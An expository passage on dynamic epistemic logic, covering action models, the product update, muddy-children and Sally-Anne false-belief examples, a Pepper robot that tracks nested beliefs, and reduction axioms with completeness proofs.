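Events e and f never happen in this example. The modeller includes e to represent what b believes about the actual event, and f to represent what b believes a believes about b. The fourth world of the original card game had a similar role.

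Sink (2026), in *Simplicial Actions for Distributed Protocols*, models a message with content p that agent a sends to agent b and that may get lost. The model needs three events: "sent and received", "sent but lost" and "nothing sent". Agent a cannot tell the first two apart. Agent b recognises a message that arrives, but believes that nothing was sent if the message is lost. A third agent, c, always believes that nothing was sent. The first two events have p as their precondition, and the third has ⊤.

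If the message arrives, b believes p, but a does not know whether b does. General A was in the same position after sending the first messenger.

### The child who pretended to sleep

The product update can now account for the 24 worlds in Baltag, Moss and Solecki's scene where child c pretends to be asleep. The scene starts from the muddy children model with seven worlds, of which 110 is the actual one. Child c is not sure whether a and b really whispered.

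Let ψ be what a and b whisper, "neither a nor b knows whether their own forehead is muddy". The action model has four events.

| Event | Precondition | Events a and b consider possible | Events c considers possible | Worlds contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m: they whisper while c listens | ψ | l | m, n | 5 |
| n: they are silent while c listens | ⊤ | t | m, n | 7 |
| l: they whisper while c sleeps | ψ | l | t | 5 |
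| t: nobody says anything and c sleeps | ⊤ | t | t | 7 |

The precondition ψ fails at 100 and 010, where the only muddy child already knows. It holds at the other five worlds, so m and l contribute five worlds each. The other two events can happen at all seven worlds and contribute seven each, for a total of 24.

The actual world is now (110, m). Child a could previously confuse 110 only with 010, and takes the event to be l. Since (010, l) does not exist, a considers only (110, l) possible and believes that their own forehead is muddy. The same holds for b. Child c considers four worlds possible: (110, m), (111, m), (110, n) and (111, n). Child a knows about the mud on their own forehead only in the first, so c suspects that a knows but isn't sure.

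Neither a nor b is aware of this. At (110, l), c's arrows lead only to (110, t) and (111, t), where nobody has whispered. So a and b believe that c does not consider it possible that a knows.

Baltag and colleagues wrote down what they expected each child to believe and then checked the model against it. They point out that the whispering changes what a and b believe about c's knowledge, even though it was not about c. For example, a now believes that a is muddy, and c can see a's forehead, so a also believes that c knows a is muddy, which a did not believe before. However, c knew a fact before the whispering exactly when a and b afterwards have the common belief that c knows it. By working out whose foreheads are muddy, a and b can reconstruct everything c knew just before the whispering. They are wrong only in believing that c's state of mind hasn't changed since.

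Suppose a and b then tell everyone that they now know whether they are muddy. This is true at only one of the worlds c considers possible, (110, m), so c learns that her suspicion was right and that her own forehead is clean. If c had been asleep, no world she considered possible would fit the remark. Baltag's later paper studies this kind of cheating in general. Credulous children can reason their way to a wrong answer, and suspicious ones can use other children's wrong answers to find the truth sooner than in the honest game.

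Calculation also corrected the researchers' expectations about another scene, in which c dozes on one side of the table and wakes to what looks like a joint confession by a and b on the other. Both sides stare at each other, so everyone can see that c suspects something. But it is common knowledge only that c suspects a conversation took place. The researchers had expected everyone to know, and to know that everyone knows, that c suspects a of knowing about the mud on a's own forehead. This fails because c considers it possible that all three children are muddy. In that case, a would consider it possible that a is clean, and if a were clean, c would see a clean face and would not suspect a of knowing about any mud there.

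### Which properties survive

A modeller who starts with a model of knowledge usually wants the updated model to represent knowledge too. The product update preserves some of the properties that distinguish knowledge from belief, provided that both the Kripke model and the action model have them.

| Property of an agent's arrows | Preserved? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Yes | If w has an arrow to itself and e has one to itself, so does (w, e) |
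| Transitive | Yes | The arrows from w to v to u and from e to f to g can each be shortened to one |
| Euclidean | Yes | The condition holds separately for the worlds and for the events |
| Serial | Not always | There may be arrows from w to v and from e to f although f cannot happen at v |

As with public announcements, seriality is the exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a condition that guarantees it. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the events that a considers possible when e happens. For every event e, the formula pre(e) → K̂_a(pre(f₁) ∨ pre(f₂) ∨ …) must be valid. Whenever e can happen, a must consider possible some world where at least one of those events could happen. The misleading announcement violates this condition if b already knows p, because b then considers no world possible in which a could be learning that p is false.

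If every agent's arrows in the action model are reflexive, transitive and Euclidean, updating an S5 model gives another S5 model. Public announcements, semi-private announcements and the card peek all meet this condition. No agent in them is mistaken about what is happening, although some may not know which event it is. In a completely private announcement, b has no arrow from e to itself and so rules out the event that really happens. Any model of secrecy or deception that works this way describes belief, even if everyone starts with knowledge.

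### What the product update assumes about memory

Anyone using the product update also assumes a particular kind of agent. The logician Johan van Benthem identified it by looking at long sequences of events. If we update a model repeatedly with the same action model and record each outcome as a history, which is a starting world followed by the events so far, we get a branching tree. He characterised the trees that arise this way by three properties, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as perfect recall, no miracles and uniformity.

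| Property | What it means | In the card game |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | If an agent confuses two histories now, it already confused them before the latest event | Bob could tell rr from rw, so no later event can make him confuse them |
| No miracles | If an agent confuses two histories and the same event happens in both, it still confuses them | If Ann does not look, she still cannot tell rr from rw |
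| Uniformity | If an agent cannot tell two events apart on one occasion, it never can, unless it can already tell the histories before them apart | If Bob once fails to tell a look from no look, he will fail again whenever the cards leave him in doubt |

Van Benthem and Liu (2004), in *Diversity of Logical Agents in Games*, prove a version of this result for agents whose confusions run both ways, as in S5. They combine no miracles and uniformity into one condition. They also require that if two histories are bisimilar, so that agents have the same knowledge in both, any event that can happen after one can happen after the other. A tree comes from repeated product updates with one action model exactly when it meets these conditions.

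The proof reconstructs the two models from the tree. The starting points form the Kripke model. The action model contains every event in the tree, and an agent cannot tell two events apart if, anywhere in the tree, the agent cannot tell apart two histories that end in those events. Because of the condition about bisimilar histories, each event has a formula, possibly infinitely long, that describes exactly where it can happen. This formula becomes the event's precondition.

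Agents in the product update may be unable to tell some events apart, but they must have perfect recall. Van Benthem and Liu give a counterexample to perfect recall in which someone knows before drinking that they will be boring afterwards, but may not know that they are boring once they have drunk. This cannot happen in the product update to an agent who recognises the event. If the agent knew beforehand that φ would hold after the event, they know φ afterwards, because they consider only the results of that event possible and φ holds in all of them.

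They contrast this agent with one that remembers only the latest event. An example is a player in a repeated game who follows the Tit-for-Tat strategy, cooperating or defecting by copying the opponent's last move. A player with no other memory can never know that something has happened twice. Such agents need a different update rule, which uses only their uncertainty about the latest event and ignores their earlier uncertainty about the world.

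Preconditions also limit what the product update can describe, since they depend only on the current model. In the muddy children puzzle, the father says only once that somebody is muddy, but the precondition would allow him to repeat it because it remains true. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues (2008), in *Merging Frameworks for Interaction*, add a protocol, which lists the sequences of events that may occur. A protocol for polite conversation, for example, can prevent people from saying everything at the start, even if it is all true. Protocols can invalidate laws of public announcement logic. Announcing one thing and then another normally has the same effect as one longer announcement, but this law fails if the protocol allows only the short ones.

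### Does the modeller still do all the work?

A sceptic may object that action models only move the difficulty. Dynamic epistemic logic was supposed to calculate what agents believe after an event, but the modeller has to specify by hand what every agent thinks is happening. In the example of the pretended sleep, the modeller draws an arrow from m to l to represent that a and b believe c is asleep.

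The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a narrower objection to the card peek. In the action model, Bob considers it possible that Ann looks and sees a white card, even though he knows his card is red. The encyclopedia accepts this criticism and agrees that a modeller could draw a different graph for a Bob who knows his own card. It defends the simpler graph because that graph contains only what the agents can tell about the event. Bob's knowledge of his card is already in the Kripke model, and the product update combines the two models. In the result, Bob has no arrow from rr to any world where Ann has seen a white card.

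This separation lets a modeller reuse the graph. Suppose that Ann might have looked straight after the deal, before telling Bob anything about her own card. We can apply the same three events to the original four worlds. Each deal allows *none* and exactly one of *red* and *white*, so eight of the twelve pairs survive, and they represent the new situation correctly. A graph built on the assumption that Bob's card is red would have been wrong for the two deals in which it is white.

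The reply partly answers the objection. The modeller has to decide what the agents can observe, but not what follows from that about the cards, the agents' knowledge or later events. In the example of the pretended sleep, the 24 worlds follow from four lines of a table.

The reply assumes that what an agent can observe doesn't depend on what the world is like. Suppose Bob stays in the room and would notice Ann looking only if he were wearing his glasses. Then no single set of arrows for Bob is right in every world. A modeller can repair this by splitting each event into two, one with the precondition that Bob is wearing his glasses and one with the precondition that he isn't. This doubles the number of events and builds part of the situation into them. *Opaque Updates* (2020) treats the related problem of an agent who is uncertain how an update will behave. It uses a modified logic in which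 the same update can behave differently in different worlds, and connects such cases with perfect recall and no miracles.

Drawing the right graph from an informal description is also often hard, as Baltag and colleagues admit. They suggest writing down in a formal language what each agent should think is happening. Every finite action model has a sentence in that language that describes it completely, apart from differences that don't affect any result, and standard methods can construct the graph from that sentence. Baltag and colleagues call the process tedious but think it is worth knowing about.

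Modellers can also build complicated events from simple ones by combining the action models for two successive events into a single model whose events are pairs (e, f). Its arrows follow the same rule as in the product update, and the precondition of (e, f) is pre(e) ∧ [A, e]pre(f), which means that e can happen and f can happen after it. Baltag replaces the graphs in formulas with expressions, partly because a graph is an odd thing to have inside a formula. The simplest expressions stand for a test of whether something is true or a change to a basic fact. Operations combine these into sequences and choices, make an agent suspect that an event is happening, or let a group learn of an event together. In the last case, the event happens and each member privately learns that the group is learning of it together. Letting a group of one learn the result of a test gives the completely private announcement.

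Different graphs can represent the same event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix G* calls two action models equivalent if they can happen in the same situations and always produce bisimilar results. For example, we could split *none* into "Ann does not look and Bob's card is red" and "Ann does not look and it is white", with Ann unable to tell these apart. The resulting model of the card peek would be the same. An algorithm can decide whether two action models are equivalent, so modellers who have drawn different graphs of an event can check whether they disagree about it.

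Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026) automate the construction of action models for one kind of event, private messages between agents that nobody else can overhear. Their procedure, which *Consistent Update Synthesis via Privatized Beliefs* (2024) also describes, starts from a formula for what the message should bring about. It builds an action model that makes this formula true, keeps the agents' beliefs consistent where possible, and avoids giving them unrelated new beliefs. They also replace the product update with one that keeps only the pairs reachable from the actual world.

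In the example of the pretended sleep, this would remove eight of the 24 worlds. From (110, m), c's arrows lead to only four of the twelve worlds in which c is listening, and no path of arrows leads to the other eight. Removing those eight does not change the answer to any question about what the children believe. The modeller still has to write the goal formula, and so has to decide what the message is meant to make the agents believe.

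## How does an agent come to hold a false belief about a change it did not see?

An agent comes to hold a false belief when an event changes a fact and the agent thinks a different event happened. The action models described so far leave out changes to basic facts, such as moving things, switching off lights and cancelling trains.

### Events that change facts

To represent such events, the modeller adds a fourth component to the action model, which becomes A = (E, Q, pre, post). The postcondition post(e) lists the basic facts that event e makes true and those it makes false, joined by "and". If e changes nothing, its postcondition is ⊤. The product update pairs worlds with events and draws the arrows as before. Only the rule for facts is new:

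p is true at (w, e) exactly when: post(e) makes p true, or p was true at w and post(e) does not make it false

An event's precondition must hold before the event, and its postcondition holds after it. For example, someone can truthfully announce that a lamp is off only if it is already off, but switching the lamp off has the postcondition that it is off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general version, in which each event assigns a formula to each basic fact. The fact is true after the event exactly when its formula was true before. Flipping a light switch, for example, assigns "the light is not on" to "the light is on", so a single event covers both switching the light on and switching it off. With simple lists of facts, the modeller needs a separate event for each.

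### Sally and Anne

Sally puts a marble into a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box, and then Sally comes back. Psychologists tell young children this story, which goes back to work by Wimmer and Perner in 1983, and ask where Sally believes the marble is. The correct answer is "in the basket", but children under four generally answer "in the box". Researchers have since given similar stories to robots and language models.

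*Seeing is Believing* (Bolander 2018) formalises the story in dynamic epistemic logic. Let *basket* mean "the marble is in the basket" and *box* mean "the marble is in the box", and let s be Sally and a be Anne. Just after Sally leaves, both correctly believe that the marble is in the basket. One world, w, is enough to represent this, and each agent's only arrow leads from w back to w.

Anne's action needs two events.

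| Event | Precondition | Postcondition | Events Anne considers possible | Events Sally considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *move* (actual) | ⊤ | ¬basket ∧ box | *move* | *nothing* |
| *nothing* | ⊤ | ⊤ | *nothing* | *nothing* |

Both events can happen at w, so one world becomes two.

| New world | Where the marble is | Worlds Anne considers possible there | Worlds Sally considers possible there |
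|---|---|---|---|
| (w, *move*) (actual) | box | (w, *move*) | (w, *nothing*) |
| (w, *nothing*) | basket | (w, *nothing*) | (w, *nothing*) |

Sally's arrow from w leads to w, and her arrow from *move* leads to *nothing*. Her arrow from (w, *move*) therefore leads to (w, *nothing*). Three formulas are true at the actual world:

- B_s basket, because the marble is in the basket at the only world Sally considers possible.
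- B_a B_s basket, because Anne's only arrow leads back to the actual world, where B_s basket is true.
- B_s B_a basket, because Sally's arrow leads to (w, *nothing*), and Anne's arrow from there leads back to the same world, where the marble is in the basket.

The world (w, *nothing*) is a copy of w, so Sally's beliefs are the same as before Anne moved the marble. Her return to the room, which both of them see, doesn't change where she thinks the marble is. The arrows are the same as in a completely private announcement to Anne, but the new fact is a postcondition instead of a precondition.

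A child who answers "in the box" attributes their own belief to Sally. We can describe such a child, c, by the principle B_c φ → B_c B_s φ, "whatever the child believes, the child believes that Sally believes". Bolander contrasts this with Hintikka's principle K_a K_b φ → K_a φ, which holds because whatever someone knows is true. Its counterpart for belief, B_a B_b φ → B_a φ, is not valid. An agent who obeyed either belief principle could not think that the marble is in the box and that Sally believes it is in the basket without having contradictory beliefs or attributing them to Sally.

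### Making the arrows depend on who is watching

The calculation gives the right answer, but Bolander is not satisfied with it. Suppose Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble. Under the same action model, she still ends up believing that the marble is in the basket, which is wrong. The modeller has built Sally's absence into the description of Anne's action, but whether Sally sees the action depends on the situation.

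Bolander wants an artificial agent to be able to hear such a story, formalise it and answer questions about it, and therefore sets two requirements. A formalism should be *robust*, able to handle as many false-belief tasks as possible, with no fixed limit on how deeply the beliefs are nested. It should also be *faithful*, so that each step of the story corresponds to a formal action in an obvious way, without ingenuity or extra information. Of the six earlier systems that Bolander reviews, four handle only one or two levels of belief, one based on hybrid logic has no explicit actions, and one based on the cognitive architecture ACT-R requires someone to specify who observes whom at each point in the story.

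Bolander's solution is to attach a condition to each arrow of the action model. The product update then uses this rule:

Agent i has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when: i has an arrow from w to v, and the condition on i's arrow from e to f is true at w

The conditions use new basic facts of the form "i sees j", which mean that agent i observes everything agent j does. In the revised model of Anne's action, Sally has an arrow from *move* to itself if she sees Anne, and one from *move* to *nothing* if she doesn't. The same two events work for any agent who changes any fact. Anyone who sees the agent learns of the change, and everyone else thinks nothing happened.

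A second general action changes who sees whom. The story then has four steps: Sally puts the marble into the basket, Sally and Anne stop seeing each other, Anne moves the marble to the box, and they start seeing each other again. If we leave out the second and fourth steps, Sally correctly believes that the marble is in the box.

The modeller must still choose who notices this change. In Bolander's version, only the agents who start or stop watching do. One could argue that anyone observing them should notice too; Bolander replies that someone in a room with their spouse will see what the spouse does but may miss the moment when the spouse stops paying attention to them.

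### Sally at the window

Now suppose that Sally leaves and then secretly watches Anne through a window. Before Anne moves the marble, the model has two worlds, u and v, both with the marble in the basket. Sally sees Anne in u, the actual world, but not in v. Sally can tell these worlds apart, so her arrows lead from u to u and from v to v. Anne thinks nobody is watching, so her arrows from both worlds lead to v. After the move, three worlds are relevant.

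| New world | Where the marble is | Does Sally see Anne? | Worlds Anne considers possible there | Worlds Sally considers possible there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, *move*) (actual) | box | yes | (v, *move*) | (u, *move*) |
| (v, *move*) | box | no | (v, *move*) | (v, *nothing*) |
| (v, *nothing*) | basket | no | (v, *nothing*) | (v, *nothing*) |

No path from the actual world reaches (u, *nothing*), so we can ignore it. Sally's arrows from (u, *move*) and (v, *move*) lead to worlds with different events because she sees Anne in u but not in v.

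Each agent has exactly one arrow from each world, so we can check a nested belief by following a single path from the actual world. All of these formulas are true at the actual world.

| Formula | Worlds along the path | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| B_s box | (u, *move*) | Sally believes that the marble is in the box |
| B_a box | (v, *move*) | Anne believes this too |
| B_a B_s basket | (v, *move*), (v, *nothing*) | Anne believes that Sally thinks it is in the basket |
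| B_s B_a B_s basket | (u, *move*), (v, *move*), (v, *nothing*) | Sally believes that Anne believes this |
| B_a B_s B_a basket | (v, *move*), (v, *nothing*), (v, *nothing*) | Anne believes that Sally thinks Anne believes the marble is in the basket |

Both agents are right about the marble, but Anne is wrong about what Sally believes, and Sally knows it. In Bolander's own example, which has the same structure, John watches through a window as Mary moves a chocolate bar.

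An ordinary action model, whose arrows have no conditions, needs at least three events to produce this result. Bolander's proof depends on the arrows Sally needs. She correctly believes that the marble is in the box, so she needs an arrow from *move* to itself. For Anne to believe that Sally missed the move, Sally also needs an arrow from *move* to *nothing*. But without conditions, both arrows apply in every world, so in the world Anne considers possible, Sally would be unsure where the marble is instead of believing that it is in the basket.

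The smallest ordinary event model that works has three events: Anne moves the marble and Sally sees it, Anne moves it unseen, and nothing happens. Its arrows have the same structure as those of the final model, so a modeller who can draw it has already solved the puzzle. With n agents, an ordinary event model that covers every case needs 2^(n−1) + 1 events, or 513 for ten agents, while Bolander's needs two.

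This argument is about convenience, since every action model with conditions on its arrows has an equivalent ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix I* reports a similar result for generalised arrow updates, which Kooi and Renne introduced in 2011 and which put conditions on both ends of an arrow. These updates can describe exactly the same changes to a model as action models, but some are exponentially smaller than any equivalent action model.

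### Languages for describing who observes what

Other researchers let a program build the action model. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that several high-level action languages exist for this purpose. In these languages, the modeller writes short statements about what an action does and who observes it.

Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2015), in *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, introduce such a language, called mA+. In their example, a coin lies in a locked box, and agent A has the key. A wants to find out which side is up and wants B, but not C, to know that she has found out. She can distract C, signal to B to look at the box, open it and peek inside. The statements put agents into three classes, depending on the situation:

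- Full observers, such as A, learn the result of the action.
- Partial observers, such as B, see A peek but don't learn the result.
- Oblivious agents, such as C, think that nothing happened.

An agent can move from one class to another, since distracting C changes what C will observe later.

*Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024) shows that a later version of the language, mA∗, gives the wrong answer for Sally at the window. The modeller writes that Anne observes the move and that Sally observes it if she is watching. The original mA∗ method checks these conditions only at the actual world, where Sally is watching. It therefore builds an action model in which both agents openly observe the move, and Anne ends up believing that Sally knows where the marble is.

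Buckingham and colleagues instead check the conditions at every world and create a separate event for each resulting set of observers. For the window story, the program generates the same three events that a modeller would otherwise have to draw. As a result, a fact no longer always becomes common knowledge among everyone who observes it, because some observers may not know about the others. In another of their examples, B has secretly bugged A's phone and hears the same news as A, but A believes that B has heard nothing. Buckingham and colleagues do not settle whether their method always preserves KD45.

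In *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024) propose a language with separate operators for knowledge and belief. They concentrate on formulas that nest these operators at most two deep. Such formulas can express Anne's mistake about Sally, but not Sally's awareness of it, which takes three levels.

### A robot that keeps track of beliefs

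*Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes putting Bolander's approach into a humanoid robot called Pepper. Two people stand behind a table with three coloured cubes and three lidded boxes. Cameras track the people's faces and hands, and markers identify the cubes and boxes. The program records that a person has picked up a cube when their hand comes close enough to it, and that they have put it in a box when the cube then disappears at the box's opening.

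Each recorded action updates an epistemic state using a simplified product update, which makes two copies of the current worlds. The action changes the facts in one copy, and the arrows of agents who saw it stay within that copy. Everyone else's arrows lead to the unchanged copy. When someone asks "Where does A believe the red cube is?", the program looks for a box x such that "A believes the cube is in x" is true. Questions about nested beliefs work the same way, to any depth. Earlier robots typically stored a separate set of beliefs for each person and handled only one level.

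Fifty people who had not worked with the robot before acted out the Sally-Anne story in pairs. The robot correctly identified the false belief in all 25 runs, but in most of them the participants had to repeat at least one action because the robot had missed it. The most common reason was that they moved a cube too fast, which blurred the marker. The result is stronger evidence for the robot's reasoning than for its perception, and a robot working unattended could not rely on people to repeat their actions.

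Dissing and Bolander then designed a new task on paper and acted it out in front of the robot. The red cube starts in box 1, and three people, A, B and C, are in the room.

1. A leaves.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B now both correctly believe the cube is in box 2, but each believes the other thinks it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly, although nobody had programmed it for this task. Dissing and Bolander believe it was the first robot to pass a false-belief task with more than one level.

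The robot can also use what it has inferred to decide when to speak. If someone says they have come for a particular cube, it tells them where the cube is only if they have a false belief about its location. It also treats reaching for a box as a sign that the person wants something they believe is inside. A more recent robot, described in *MindHelper* (2026), likewise ignores a false belief until the belief hinders the person. It then helps, for example by fetching an apple the person has been looking for in the wrong place.

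Pepper's program assumes that people in the room see one another and that everyone present notices when somebody comes or goes, so it doesn't account for someone watching through a window. It treats the robot's own view of the table as always correct. It also assumes that people who miss an event suspect nothing, but if Sally knew that Anne wanted the marble, she might well wonder what had happened while she was out.

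Neither test required anyone to discover that they were wrong. In the second task, C has put the cube back by the time A returns, so A finds it in the expected box. If the cube had been in another box, the robot's model would have had A still believing it was in box 1, even after taking it out of the other box. The update changes only the facts that an action changes, so it leaves A's outdated belief in place. The robot can tell people that a cube has moved, but its model cannot represent them changing their minds. Many other false-belief stories involve lies or corrections, and Dissing and Bolander say that these need models that also rank worlds by plausibility.

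## How can one prove what agents will know after an event?

We can prove what agents will know after an event by using axioms that turn a statement about what holds afterwards into an equivalent statement about what holds beforehand. The product update lets us work out what agents know in only one model at a time. For example, we can use it to work out what Bob knows after Ann may have looked at his card, but not what holds in every situation where somebody may have looked at something. To prove general claims, we need a proof system, a list of axioms and rules that yields exactly the valid formulas, those that are true at every world of every model.

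Logicians already had proof systems for knowledge and belief, including S5 and KD45. Extending these systems to cover events takes only four more axioms, called reduction axioms, and one rule.

### The four reduction axioms

There is one axiom for each way of building the formula that follows [A, e].

| Formula after the event | Reduction axiom |
|---|---|
| Basic fact | [A, e]p ↔ (pre(e) → p) |
| "Not" | [A, e]¬φ ↔ (pre(e) → ¬[A, e]φ) |
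| "And" | [A, e](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ([A, e]φ ∧ [A, e]ψ) |
| Knowledge | [A, e]K_a φ ↔ (pre(e) → ⋀ K_a [A, f]φ) |

The symbol ⋀ joins the formulas K_a [A, f]φ with "and", one for each event f that agent a considers possible when e happens. If e cannot happen at a world, every formula of the form [A, e]φ is true there, so both sides of every axiom are true. We therefore need to check only the worlds where e can happen.

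Remarks and glances don't change basic facts, so a basic fact p is true after an event e exactly when it was true before. If the event changes p, we replace p on the right-hand side of the axiom with the formula that determines its new value. For Anne's move of the marble, [A, *move*]box reduces to ⊤, because the move always puts the marble in the box. The other three axioms stay the same.

**"Not".** An event that can happen at a world leads to exactly one new epistemic state, where φ is either true or false. So ¬φ holds after the event exactly when φ does not. The axiom needs the condition pre(e) because, where e cannot happen, [A, e]φ and [A, e]¬φ are both true.

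**"And".** Both parts must be true in the new epistemic state, so we can check them separately.

Suppose event e can happen at world w. In the updated model, agent a's arrows from (w, e) lead to the pairs (v, f) where a considers v possible at w, a considers f possible when e happens, and f's precondition, pre(f), is true at v. Agent a knows φ after e exactly when φ is true at all these pairs.

For each event f that a cannot rule out, and every world v that a considers possible, if pre(f) is true at v, then φ must be true at (v, f). By the truth clause for events, this means that [A, f]φ is true at every world a considers possible, so the requirement is K_a [A, f]φ. Combining these requirements for all such f gives the right-hand side of the axiom.

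An agent knows φ after an event if it knew beforehand that φ would hold after each event it now considers possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who watches a friend become elated during a phone call. She doesn't know what the friend is hearing, but she knows it is good news, because every message she considers possible is good news.

In the card game, Bob returns to the room and cannot tell whether Ann looked at his card. By the axiom, he now knows that she knows its colour only if he knew beforehand that she would know it after *red*, after *white* and after *none*. He did not know this for *none*, because Ann learns nothing if she doesn't look. So Bob does not know that Ann knows the colour, and we can work this out without drawing the new model.

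### Public announcements

A public announcement of φ is an action model with one event, whose precondition is φ and which every agent recognises. The long "and" in the knowledge axiom then has only one part:

[!φ]K_a ψ ↔ (φ → K_a [!φ]ψ)

The other three axioms are the same as before, with φ in place of pre(e).

We can use these axioms to prove that a Moore sentence always becomes false when it is announced. Let μ be Ann's statement "My card is red, and you don't know that it is", or r_a ∧ ¬K_b r_a.

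1. [!μ]K_b r_a is equivalent to μ → K_b [!μ]r_a, by the knowledge axiom.
2. This is equivalent to μ → K_b (μ → r_a), by the axiom for basic facts.
3. The formula μ → r_a is a tautology, because r_a is part of μ. Bob knows every tautology, so the formula in step 2 is valid.

After Ann says μ, Bob therefore always knows that her card is red, so μ is then false. The proof holds for every model, not only the four-world model of the card game.

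### Two proofs about a private message

Suppose agent a receives a completely private message that p is true. The real event e has precondition p, and a considers only e possible. Agent b considers only event f possible, which has precondition ⊤.

| Step | Does a believe p afterwards? | Does b believe p afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [A, e]B_a p | [A, e]B_b p |
| Knowledge axiom | p → B_a [A, e]p | p → B_b [A, f]p |
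| Axiom for basic facts | p → B_a (p → p) | p → B_b (⊤ → p) |
| Simplify | ⊤ | p → B_b p |

The first formula reduces to a tautology, so a always believes p after the message. The second reduces to p → B_b p, which means that if p is true, b already believed it. The message therefore doesn't affect whether b believes p. In the cancelled train example, p was true and b was undecided, so p → B_b p was false, and b is still undecided afterwards.

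The two calculations differ only in which event the knowledge axiom puts on the right-hand side. For a it is e, whose precondition is p, and for b it is f, whose precondition is empty.

### Why these axioms are enough

A proof system is sound if every formula it proves is valid, and complete if it proves every valid formula. The arguments above show that the reduction axioms are sound. The completeness proof uses the fact that these axioms can remove events from any formula.

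Each axiom moves [A, e] past one "not", "and" or K. We apply them repeatedly until the operator reaches a basic fact and disappears. If a formula contains several event operators, we start with an innermost one. We also need the rule that if φ is provable, so is [A, e]φ, which lets us replace part of a formula with an equivalent. The right-hand side of an axiom is often longer than the left, so it isn't obvious that the process ends. Baltag and colleagues prove that it does by ranking formulas so that the right-hand side of each axiom ranks below the left.

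Let φ be any valid formula, and let φ′ be the result of removing its events. Because the axioms are sound, φ′ is also valid. It contains only K operators, so the older, complete system for knowledge can prove it. The reduction axioms prove that φ and φ′ are equivalent, so the full system proves φ.

The argument works for any complete logic of knowledge or belief, provided that the events always turn models in the logic's class into models in that same class. Some events violate this condition for KD45 by turning a KD45 model into one that is not KD45.

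It also follows that event operators add no expressive power to the basic language, since anything we can say with them we can also say with K operators alone. An agent's present knowledge therefore determines what it would know after any event.

However, the formula without events can be much longer. In the knowledge axiom for announcements, φ appears once on the left and twice on the right. Let F₁ be K_a p, let F₂ be [!F₁]K_a p, let F₃ be [!F₂]K_a p, and so on. F₁₀ contains ten K operators, but if we apply the axioms without simplifying, the result contains 1,023. We could shorten this result, but *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) cites a proof that some properties need exponentially longer formulas in epistemic logic than they do with announcements.

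### Combining two events into one

The proof system can also treat two successive events as one, using the combined action model whose events are pairs (e, f). If we write A ∘ B for this model, called the composition of A and B, the axiom is:

[A, e][B, f]φ ↔ [A ∘ B, (e, f)]φ

The axiom holds because updating twice produces worlds of the form ((w, e), f), while updating once with the composition produces worlds of the form (w, (e, f)). Corresponding worlds exist under the same conditions and have the same facts and arrows.

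For example, suppose agent a privately receives the message p, and then agent b privately receives it too. In the table, the first digit is 1 if a receives the message, and the second is 1 if b does.

| Event | Precondition | Event a considers possible | Event b considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (actual) | p | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | p | 10 | 00 |
| 01 | p | 00 | 01 |
| 00 | ⊤ | 00 | 00 |

Both agents come to believe p, and each thinks that only they received the message. The axioms reduce the statement "a will believe that b believes p" to p → B_a (p → B_b p). So a will believe that b believes p only if a already believed that if p is true, b believes it.

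Two public announcements combine into one in the same way:

[!φ][!ψ]χ ↔ [!(φ ∧ [!φ]ψ)]χ

Announcing φ and then ψ has the same effect as the single announcement "φ is true, and ψ will be true after φ is announced". Announcing φ ∧ ψ may have a different effect. For example, if p is true and Bob doesn't know it, someone can truthfully tell him p and then say "Now you know p", but they could not truthfully start by saying "p is true and you know it".

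### Why common knowledge doesn't reduce

The reduction method stops working if we add the common knowledge operator C_G to the language. A model with three worlds shows that [!φ]C_G ψ is not equivalent to φ → C_G [!φ]ψ, although the knowledge axiom gives the analogous equivalence for individual knowledge.

| World | p | q | Worlds a considers possible there | Worlds b considers possible there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
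| w (actual) | true | true | w, x | w |
| x | false | true | w, x | x, y |
| y | true | false | y | x, y |

Announcing p deletes x. Only w is then reachable from w, so q becomes common knowledge and [!p]C_G q is true at w. But before the announcement, a has an arrow from w to x, and b has one from x to y. At y, p is true and q is false, so [!p]q is false there, and C_G [!p]q is therefore false at w. The proposed axiom fails because the truth of C_G [!p]q at w depends on a path through x, which the announcement deletes.

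No other axiom could remove announcements from every statement about common knowledge, because Baltag and colleagues prove that some of these statements have no equivalent without announcements, even one that uses C_G. For each number n, they construct two single-agent models with one-way arrows. The first is a ring of 2n + 2 worlds, with q true at just one world and p true at all but one. From the world just after the q-world, the only path back to the q-world goes through the world where p is false, so announcing p cuts that path. The second model adds a detour of n worlds that starts and ends at the q-world, with p true all along it. A path from the detour back to the q-world therefore remains after the announcement.

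Formulas without announcements and with at most n nested operators cannot distinguish the two starting points. Ordinary K operators don't reach far enough along the paths to detect the difference. Common knowledge operators cover every path, but before the announcement every world in each model is reachable from every other. For any proposed equivalent, we can therefore choose n large enough that it cannot distinguish the starting points. Baltag and colleagues also prove that, once the language includes common knowledge, private announcements can express things that public ones cannot.

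Completeness therefore needs a different argument and a new rule. For public announcements, the rule has two premises:

- χ → [!φ]ψ
- (χ ∧ φ) → E_G χ

From these we may infer χ → [!φ]C_G ψ. By the second premise, if χ and φ are true at a world, χ is true at every world its arrows lead to. So if a path starts at a world where χ is true and remains after the announcement, χ is true at every world on it. By the first premise, ψ is then true at each of those worlds after the announcement.

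For example, let m be the father's statement that at least one child is muddy. If we take ⊤ for χ and m for both φ and ψ, the premises become [!m]m and E_G ⊤, which are both valid. So [!m]C_G m is also valid, which means that the father's statement always becomes common knowledge.

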